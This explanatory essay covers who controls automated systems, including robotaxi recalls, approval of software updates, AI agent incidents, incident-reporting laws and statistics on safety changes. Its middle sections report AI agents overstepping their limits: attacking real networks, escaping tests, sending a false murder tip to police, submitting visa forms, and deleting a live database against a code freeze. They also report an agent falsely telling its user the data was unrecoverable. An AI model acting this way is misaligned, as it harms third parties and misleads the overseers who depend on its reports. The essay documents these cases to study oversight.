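A common standard applies to every manufacturer before its own cars crash, whereas a US recall usually follows evidence of a defect in one company's product. But the Chinese measures deal mainly with drivers who trust the system too much or stop watching. At 116 km/h a car covers about 32 metres a second, so even an attentive driver needs an earlier warning than the one Xiaomi described.

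### Who is in charge of a driverless car?

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who is supposed to take over. The software steers, brakes and makes nearly all decisions on the road. Remote staff can view the car's camera feeds and respond to its requests for information, such as whether a lane is closed. At Waymo, the largest US operator, they provide guidance to the software but do not steer the car. The company decides where its cars may go, when they must request help and when to withdraw them. It answers to regulators, who can restrict or suspend its service.

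Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, let its driverless cars pull over on their own after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

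Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible because a stopped car can cause another crash, but it is dangerous when the software does not know where the other person is. The Cruise car started moving again within moments, before remote staff could assess the scene and stop it. That November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after certain collisions. The cars no longer decided whether to pull over after those collisions, when their information was poor.

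The company also lost authority, largely because of how it had reported the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying that the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise fixed the software within weeks, but this did not restore regulators' trust. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

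On 20 December 2025, a power cut left much of San Francisco without traffic lights, and waiting Waymo cars added to the congestion. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed. Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

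Invented numbers show how a check that normally works can fail this way. Suppose 50 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 6,000 an hour, which may be plenty on an ordinary day. If a power cut produces 7,000 requests in an hour, 1,000 are still waiting at the end of it, and the next car to ask waits:

1,000 ÷ 6,000 = 1/6 of an hour, or 10 minutes

Hiring more staff would help, but a large enough power cut would overwhelm a larger staff too. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller. After the outage, it said it would update the whole fleet with information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This moved authority from the remote staff to the car, the opposite of Cruise's change.

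Waymo's reasoning is sound for dark traffic lights, because the rule is simple and the cars had followed it thousands of times. It is weaker where the software may be wrong with high confidence, such as when a car does not recognise a road closure and so has no reason to send a query about it. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a summary of the recall. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that this had happened several times in San Francisco and Phoenix.

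Waymo began updating the software on 16 June. Five months later it recalled 4,488 vehicles after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). A second recall for similar behaviour suggests the first update did not solve the whole problem. At the end of November Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways.

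California's DMV had also barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Three had driven into construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem. Waymo loses business while its cars are kept off freeways, but the ban prevents more such incidents there even though engineers have not yet fixed the software.

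### Who has to approve a software update?

A software update can change the division of control in a whole fleet within days. The robotaxi company Zoox recalled 332 vehicles because they sometimes crossed lane lines near junctions. Some ran the old software until 18 December 2025, and every Zoox vehicle on public roads had the new version a day later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*.

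A company can release such an update without approval from a US federal regulator. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. If a company decides that its software has a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy. NHTSA can then investigate whether the remedy works, as it did with Tesla. It can also order a recall if a company refuses one.

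Companies may prefer to call a fix something other than a recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V125* (2026), Audi considered using a service campaign to fix a software fault that affected the controls for its lane departure warning, but NHTSA insisted on a recall. The label matters because a recall creates a public record of the defect and requires the company to report how many vehicles it has fixed.

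Avride's recall in August 2026 shows how late that record can appear. The company's cars carry passengers in Dallas through Uber's app, with an operator in the driver's seat, as in Tempe. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 May after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects.

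Avride recalled 223 vehicles on 19 August. It acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that sudden sideways moves could leave the operator too little time to prevent a collision. Between January and March, it had released the main fixes, which stopped the software from changing lanes when it detected a possible conflict. Every affected car had them by 27 April, nine days before the inquiry opened. The inquiry led Avride to review the crashes together and declare a defect, but it did not prompt the main repair.

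In July Avride added a collision warning for the operator and planned to install it on all its cars by the end of August. Safety engineers would rank this warning below the limits on lane changes, because it relies on the operator reacting in time. NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 26 August in *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026). The recall covers only sideways moves, so it does not resolve the inquiry's questions about slow traffic and stationary objects.

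Other regulators check more in advance. In Europe, a carmaker needs an authority's agreement for an update that affects a function the authority has approved. The FAA had to approve Boeing's new version of MCAS before the 737 MAX could fly passengers again, which took 20 months. A wait that long would be hard to justify for a fix like Avride's, since its cars would have kept making dangerous lane changes or stayed off the road while they waited. But with advance approval, someone outside the company could find a weak fix before it reached two million cars.

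The case for advance approval is stronger when an update gives the machine more authority, because the existing arrangement stays in place while the update awaits approval. In July 2026 the Associated Press reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was preparing to make hundreds of thousands of existing Teslas fully automatic. Some states, including California, require a permit before a car may drive without a human, but NHTSA would not have to approve the software first.

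## How do incidents change what AI agents may do on their own?

A robotaxi company can send new software to its whole fleet within days. A company that runs AI agents can change what they are allowed to do even faster, sometimes by editing one setting. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, choosing each one based on the result of the last. Most current agents use a large language model to make those choices. They can search the web, run commands, edit files and fill in forms.

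### What sets an agent's authority

An agent usually works through an account, and it can read, change or delete whatever that account can. The people who deploy it choose whether it works on live systems, which others depend on, or in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes should do no harm. They may add approval steps, where the agent stops until a person agrees. Logs do not limit the agent, but they record what it did, and nobody can reconstruct an incident without them.

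Developers also give agents instructions in ordinary language, such as "never make a purchase". This limits the agent's authority but not its control. If the agent's account can still buy things, only the model's compliance prevents a purchase. A written instruction is weaker than even the soft limits in a Boeing cockpit, which push back against the pilot. Removing the account's ability to buy would create a hard limit.

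### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes what the company's Claude models did on real websites. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or a credential, and got around limits on their own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

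In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police form there to report seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

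The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the staff who vet tips, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

| Question | On 18 July | After Anthropic's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who senses? | The model read the page. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip for 72 days. | New software also checks for actions of this kind. |
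| Who decides? | The model chose the task and the wording. Anthropic had chosen to use random live pages and had listed the forbidden actions. | Anthropic shut down this process and added a validation step to future tests. |
| Who acts? | The model, on a live police website. | The model, but without live internet access during internal evaluations. |
| Who can overrule? | Anthropic could have stopped the test if anyone had been watching. | The new software can also block an action. |
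| How much time do they have? | Apparently none between the model's choice and the submission. | Offline, a mistake reaches nobody, so staff have time to find it. |
| Who answers afterwards? | Anthropic, which told the police 81 days after the tip. | Still Anthropic. |

Safety engineers would rank removing internet access as a strong fix, because it works however the model behaves. But it covers only Anthropic's internal evaluations. Customers' agents still use the live web, and a model that Anthropic has tested only offline may first access real websites when a customer uses it. The evidence for the blocking software is weaker. According to Bot Mutiny, the software stopped every case in the report when Anthropic tested it on them, but its designers already knew about those cases.

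### Each fix addressed the previous failure

Anthropic had already tightened its controls that summer. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, all built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. They could therefore attack real networks, although they were authorised to attack only a simulated one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model published a malicious software package and another attacked a company's website in four runs.

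In response, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that watches for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It works at about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because it acts first and then informs a person.

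This was a sensible answer to the misconfigured tests, but it would probably not have stopped the police tip, because Anthropic had deliberately given that model internet access and submitting a form is not an attempt to escape.

Internet access granted on purpose had also caused problems in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had switched on internet access, as was its standard practice, and the model ran without its usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That rate is a poor guide to everyday use, since the task was to break into a network. AISI no longer gives models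 internet access by default in these tests.

AISI published its findings on 4 August, two months before Anthropic announced that it had taken its own evaluations offline. According to a State Department official cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), an Anthropic test model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. If Anthropic had treated AISI's findings as a warning about live access in general, it might have prevented some of the August applications.

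### Replit and Amazon

In an earlier incident, in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The customer, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

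Lemkin had withdrawn the agent's authority, but it still had control because its account could delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change code. Both changes replace an instruction with a limit that the software enforces. He also promised better backups, which would make a deletion less harmful but no less likely.

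Amazon and the press disagreed about whether AI was to blame for a service interruption in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to unnamed employees, the agent deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in. A service that customers use to track their spending was interrupted for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have, that the same thing could have happened with any tool, and that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts.

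The two accounts are compatible. An agent that works through an engineer's account inherits the engineer's permissions, including any granted by mistake. A person with too much access might never use it, but an agent may try anything the account permits. Amazon responded by requiring a second person's review for access to live systems, a remedy that fits this explanation better than it fits the label "user error".

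In March the Financial Times reported that, after several failures of Amazon's shopping site, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve changes made with AI. Amazon disputed the coverage, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

### Does approval restore control?

A reviewer who must approve an agent's action has authority over it, but she has control only if she can tell when the action is wrong and her refusal stops it.

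Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that organisations often put a "human in the loop" instead of asking whether the technology suits the work. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends a drug that the patient should not take, and the nurse who was supposed to check the advice gets the blame for missing the error. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Professionals need information about a tool's risks to correct its mistakes, but the tool may not provide that information and may even obscure it.

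Whether a reviewer can prevent an accident depends as much on their employer as on their knowledge. Kroll and colleagues point out that permission to raise a concern does not prevent an accident. Unless the organisation agrees beforehand that the concern will be decisive, the reviewer has to win the same argument every time. If a manager can approve an agent's change to meet a deadline after an engineer has rejected it, the engineer can do little more than comment.

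This argument draws on past disasters and doesn't measure how often reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. Nursing research offers little evidence on that question. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 journal reports. It counted a system as an agent if it met three tests: it pursued a goal through several actions, it changed course in response to new information, and it used outside tools, changed its environment or handed work over as circumstances required. Thirteen reports described systems that met all three, and only two of those reports evaluated nurses working with a live system. In the systems that dealt with patients, professionals kept the right to decide.

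El Arab and colleagues warn that having a nurse at the end of a workflow does not prove that anyone reviewed the output properly. The nurse may have had too little information or time, or no way to interrupt the system. They found no study of who was held responsible for AI errors or how patients obtained redress, and no proof that the systems reduced nurses' total workload. Checking may have replaced some of the work that the machine took over. The evidence is too limited to show whether approval by a nurse works.

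The case for approval steps is stronger for software agents than for cockpits, because most of an agent's actions can wait. A pilot has seconds to respond to a collision warning, but the tip to the Philadelphia police could have waited a day without harm. Anyone who compared the proposed message with the web page would have seen that the model had invented a sighting. Lemkin had already forbidden any changes, so he would surely have refused a request to delete his database.

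Kroll and colleagues quote a principle from 1915 that supports this kind of design. Under that principle, if a worker's act is essential to safety, the machine should make it "mechanically necessary" to perform that act before going on. Software can apply the same rule to an agent by refusing to run a command until someone approves it, though it cannot make that person read the command first.

Attention is therefore the scarce resource, and invented numbers show how the choice of what to approve affects it. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of which are irreversible, and a reviewer can spare 16 minutes. If she has to approve everything, she has:

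(16 × 60) ÷ 200 = 4.8 seconds per action

If she approves only the irreversible actions, she has four minutes for each. In the first arrangement, she will probably click "yes" out of habit. By Douer and Meyer's measure, a reviewer who always agrees contributes nothing to the outcome, even though her name is on every decision. The second arrangement gives her some real control, but it depends on someone correctly identifying the irreversible actions in advance. Anthropic's instructions were incomplete in this respect because they left out forms.

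Approval steps work best for a few serious actions that can wait, when the reviewer can see the evidence and their refusal is final. For other actions, removing a permission the agent doesn't need protects people better than having someone monitor its use. Bainbridge's objections to human monitoring apply as much to someone reviewing 200 routine requests as to a control room operator.

### Who investigates?

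Most AI incidents have no investigator like the NTSB, which can subpoena evidence and is separate from the companies that built the aircraft or cars it investigates. Instead, the company involved usually searches its own records, judges how serious the incident was and chooses what to publish.

Anthropic's search shows both the value and the weakness of this arrangement. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests, and reported three incidents on 30 July. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, a gap Anthropic says its staff noticed in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those files contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, and software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely. This search found nothing else as serious.

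Few outside bodies could search that many records, and Anthropic disclosed the fourth case promptly enough. But that case came to light because an outsider was going to look at the files. The closer review also relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models' conduct, so a shared blind spot could have affected the result.

The investigation of AISI's incident came closer to being independent, because a government body reported on a company's model. But AISI had designed the test and switched on the internet access, so it was partly examining its own decisions.

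Other companies have had similar incidents. An OpenAI agent broke out of a security test and breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times. Google's Gemini model got into three real companies' websites during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, Bot Mutiny reports, citing The Verge. A company that searches hard for incidents and publishes what it finds will appear to have more of them than one that keeps quiet. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose is therefore unreliable, and it gives them a reason not to look for incidents.

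### What companies must report

Reporting laws reduce that incentive by making silence an offence, at least for the gravest incidents.

| Jurisdiction | When it applies | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Since 1 January 2026 | Report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
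| New York (RAISE Act) | From 1 January 2027 | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
| EU (AI Act), most capable general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU (AI Act), high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

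California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe. A false tip that ended up in a spam folder would almost certainly not qualify, nor would 20 visa applications that nobody processed. Yet investigators can learn from such incidents before anyone is seriously harmed. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason, and the Japanese near miss of 2001 showed that instructions from TCAS and controllers could conflict before such a conflict had killed anyone.

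The deadlines also start when a company learns of an incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after discovering the tip, which would have met a 15-day limit but not a 72-hour one. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 72 days before the discovery.

After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House gave AI companies a broader duty to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Aydogan writes that a White House task force called this a national security obligation, but the task force named no penalty in its statement for companies that fail to comply.

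### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, responded to the October report by calling for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Transluce stands to gain from such work, but METR helped expose the fourth incident, which supports his call.

Some laboratories have since given independent evaluators access. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask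 for delays.

These evaluators can see records that an outside critic cannot, and they can look before anyone has reported an incident, which air accident investigators rarely do. But they are in a weaker position than bank examiners, who have a legal right of access, because METR needs an agreement with the company it examines. The company also invites the evaluators and can redact parts of the reports, whereas in an air accident investigation the NTSB invites the manufacturer.

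Anthropic needs no outside approval to return its evaluations to the live internet. It has said its monitoring must first "reliably catch behaviors like these", but it will decide for itself whether the monitoring is good enough. Washington Metro set no such condition for bringing back automatic driving, but it needed a separate commission's approval.

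## How can anyone tell whether a change of control made a system safer?

Anyone who changes how a system is controlled, whether an AI company or a railway, usually has only a short record and few accidents from which to judge whether the change made it safer. Comparing the number of accidents before and after the change, the obvious method, can mislead in several ways.

### Why before-and-after counts mislead

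Changes of control usually follow accidents, so the "before" period is often unusually bad, and the period after it would tend to be better even without a change. Suppose 100 identical railways each average two signal overruns a year. By chance alone, about five of them will have five or more in a given year. If a regulator orders a change at those five, they will average about two the next year even if the change does nothing, an apparent improvement of at least 60 per cent. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A fairer test compares the five with railways that had an equally bad year and changed nothing.

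After an accident, organizations also tend to make several fixes at once. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software, braking and staffing together and moved its testing to a short, low-speed loop. Even if the cars had no accidents afterwards, that record could not have shown which change mattered, or whether the new route was just easier.

The overall death rate can also change for unrelated reasons. NHTSA (2026) estimates that US road deaths fell from 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025. A carmaker that updated its software between those years might have seen its death rate fall by 8 per cent even if the update had no effect. The rate varies by season too. In 2014, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), it was 0.99 in the first quarter and 1.17 in the last, so a change made that summer could have looked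 harmful.

An injury rate also depends on how many people are exposed to danger. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo's robotaxis drive in California carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers injuries per mile even if the driving is no better. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in a crash, and that crashes in which an airbag inflates have fallen by as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reply because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard.

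A change may remove one kind of error and add another. Having a remote worker help a self-driving car is supposed to correct the software's mistakes, but the worker can also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered "No", the NTSB reports, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

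Waymo's injury crashes show a milder form of this. The table compares its crashes up to June 2026 with the number Waymo would expect human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
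| All types | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up about 17 per cent of human drivers' crashes but 48 per cent of Waymo's. Waymo's cars still have them less often than human drivers do, but the difference is larger for other crashes. A study of intersection crashes alone would exaggerate the overall benefit, and a study of rear-end crashes alone would understate it.

### The rule of three

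Serious accidents are so rare that a system may have none for years whether or not it is safe. A simple rule gives the most that a clean record can prove. If each trial has a chance *p* of an accident, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p. Therefore:

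p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the accident rate after *n* trials without an accident is about 3/n. The F-16's ground collision system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure, so its failure rate could have been as high as 3/1,670, or about one in 560. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use, which may not be true of test flights.

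Regulators also cannot wait for experience to confirm that a catastrophic aircraft failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, because by this rule they would need three billion hours without one.

### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a driverless fleet has never been in a fatal crash. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below the US average for 2025, it would need:

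3 ÷ (1.10 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 273 million miles

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the US research organisation RAND, made the early form of this argument. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which is based on a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken about 12.5 years to drive that far. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

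By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance required. It drives millions more each week, so it has since passed that distance. But its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that nobody was blaming the Waymo. In August 2026 a driver in Dallas hit a man crossing the street and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. The pedestrian died in hospital.

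Each death counted against the fleet increases the distance it must drive to demonstrate its safety. The next table extends the calculation using the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

| Deaths counted | Upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 273 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 572 million |

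Counting the San Francisco death or leaving it out therefore makes a difference of about 160 million miles. The national rate includes every death, so excluding crashes that the robotaxi did not cause would be unfair unless the human figure excluded such crashes too. But counting every death is unfair to the robotaxi. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate spreads that death over the miles of both cars, while a robotaxi in the same crash has the whole death counted against its own miles. A sound comparison counts the vehicles involved in fatal crashes, both for robotaxis and for human drivers.

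The average also covers rural roads, freeways and snow, while Waymo's miles are mostly on city streets in mild climates. The required mileage also changes with the death rate. The rate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.99, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* puts the rate for the first six months at 1.12, which would lower it to 268 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths.

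Showing that a fleet is safer than average is harder than showing that it is no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that proving a 20 per cent improvement would take 5 billion miles, about 18 times Waymo's total. It criticises such estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. Better statistics can reduce the error, but the fleet would still have to drive more miles to prove an improvement.

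### Less serious crashes give faster answers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo can already show a large difference in injury crashes. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers.

Such results depend on how researchers account for unreported crashes. Waymo has to report even slight contact to NHTSA, but US drivers do not tell the police about roughly a third of injury crashes. Waymo therefore raises its estimate of the human injury rate to 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. Without that adjustment the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower, rather than 82 per cent.

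*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. The three researchers read the description of each robotaxi crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They decided that 22 per cent would have been reported. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers in the same areas. The judgement is subjective, but the researchers do not work for Waymo, and two of the three had to agree on each case.

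The results varied widely between cities, so an overall average can hide a place where the change has not helped. Carrier Management (2026) lists a rate 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

All these comparisons are between robotaxis and the whole driving population, including people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. The age of the cars explains little of the gap. Waymo describes a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for recent models.

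The effect of removing the person is harder to isolate. The natural comparison is between Waymo's cars with a trained supervisor at the wheel and the same cars without one. Teoh and colleagues counted 89 Waymo crashes as reportable, 25 of which happened under supervision. But Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless cars, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for the supervised ones.

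Waymo also pools results from many software versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that the cars keep changing, so results from earlier miles may not apply to the current cars (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The comparison also leaves out freeways, where California barred the cars in November, so the ban does not contradict the good record on city streets.

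### Airbus's 90 per cent

In *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), a brochure that encourages airlines to upgrade their aircraft, Airbus says that flight envelope protections, the hard limits in its fly-by-wire software, helped cut fatal loss-of-control accidents by 90 per cent compared with aircraft that lack fly-by-wire. The brochure doesn't explain how Airbus calculated the figure or how much of the reduction came from the protections.

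The two groups also differ in many other ways. Aircraft without fly-by-wire include much older designs, with less reliable engines and instruments. They may fly more often for airlines with smaller training budgets or into airports with poorer equipment. Pilot training also changed over the decades in which airlines replaced these aircraft. The 737 MAX further complicates the comparison. It has largely conventional controls, so its two crashes may count against the group without protections, even though software with too much authority played a central part in them.

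Suppose, for illustration, that the older aircraft have ten fatal loss-of-control accidents per 100 million flights, modern aircraft without hard limits have three, and the Airbuses, which have them, have one. Newer equipment and better training would then account for seven of the nine accidents avoided. The hard limits would still be valuable, since they would cut the remaining risk by two-thirds, but they would not account for the whole 90 per cent reduction.

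The Boeing 777 and 787 are the obvious aircraft to compare with Airbuses, because they are modern fly-by-wire aircraft with soft limits. Analysts would have to match them with Airbuses that fly similar routes for similar airlines in the same years, and count accidents per flight rather than per hour, since long-haul aircraft spend more hours cruising. Even then, the cockpits differ in other ways, such as whether the two pilots' controls move together.

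A new Airbus software update also makes a cleaner test possible. After some failures, Airbus aircraft lose their normal protection against stalling, as Air France 447 did. The update keeps a limit on how far the pilot can raise the nose in that condition. According to the brochure, 20 per cent of A320-family aircraft have the update and no A330s do, so analysts could compare aircraft of the same type with and without it. They would have to allow for the possibility that the most careful airlines install it first.

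Accidents and upsets are again too rare to show quickly whether the change worked. Airbus reports no fatal loss-of-control accident in ten years and about one significant upset every two years. If a fifth of the fleet had the update and it made no difference, those aircraft would have an upset about once a decade. By the rule of three, they would need some 30 years without one to show an improvement. Most of the evidence will have to come from simulator tests, flight tests and data from ordinary flights. The pilots' union's flight test supports the claim that the protections help, but not the 90 per cent figure.

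### What experiments say about more automation

Experiments avoid the problem of rare accidents because researchers can make the automation fail whenever they like. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As machines took over more of a task, people's routine performance improved and their workload fell. But when the automation failed, people with more of it did worse and understood the situation less well, as Bainbridge had argued. This harm was most likely once the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions.

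Whether the change is then worth making depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose operators running a plant by hand have ten accidents in 10,000 shifts. Automation cuts routine accidents to one, but it fails in ten of the shifts, and its out-of-practice operators recover only half the time:

1 + (10 × 0.5) = 6 accidents

The plant is safer. If the automation fails in 20 shifts instead, the total is 11, and the plant is slightly more dangerous than before.

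Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the pattern holds outside the laboratory. Many of the experiments used simple tasks and briefly trained volunteers. Their own study used a realistic process control simulator, and more automation did not produce the expected trade-off. Wickens and colleagues answered that the study lacked a measure of routine performance and might have had too few participants to detect the effect. Both sides have a point, since the laboratory result is well established for the tasks tested, but its size is not a reliable forecast for a control room.

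A better machine may also improve the whole system less than its designers expect. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) asked 80 students to spot faulty products on a screen. They set the difficulty so that an unaided person would be right about 80 per cent of the time. Half the students then got an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time, and the others got one that was right 70 per cent.

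The best strategy was to always follow the first aid and ignore the second, but the students overruled the better aid too often and let the worse one influence them. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right made them rely more on the better aid but did not stop them following the worse one. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat such a task as teamwork and feel they should give each partner a say. Students judging bars on a screen differ greatly from pilots, but the study shows why testing a machine alone cannot establish whether giving it a larger role will help.

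### Does partial driving automation prevent crashes?

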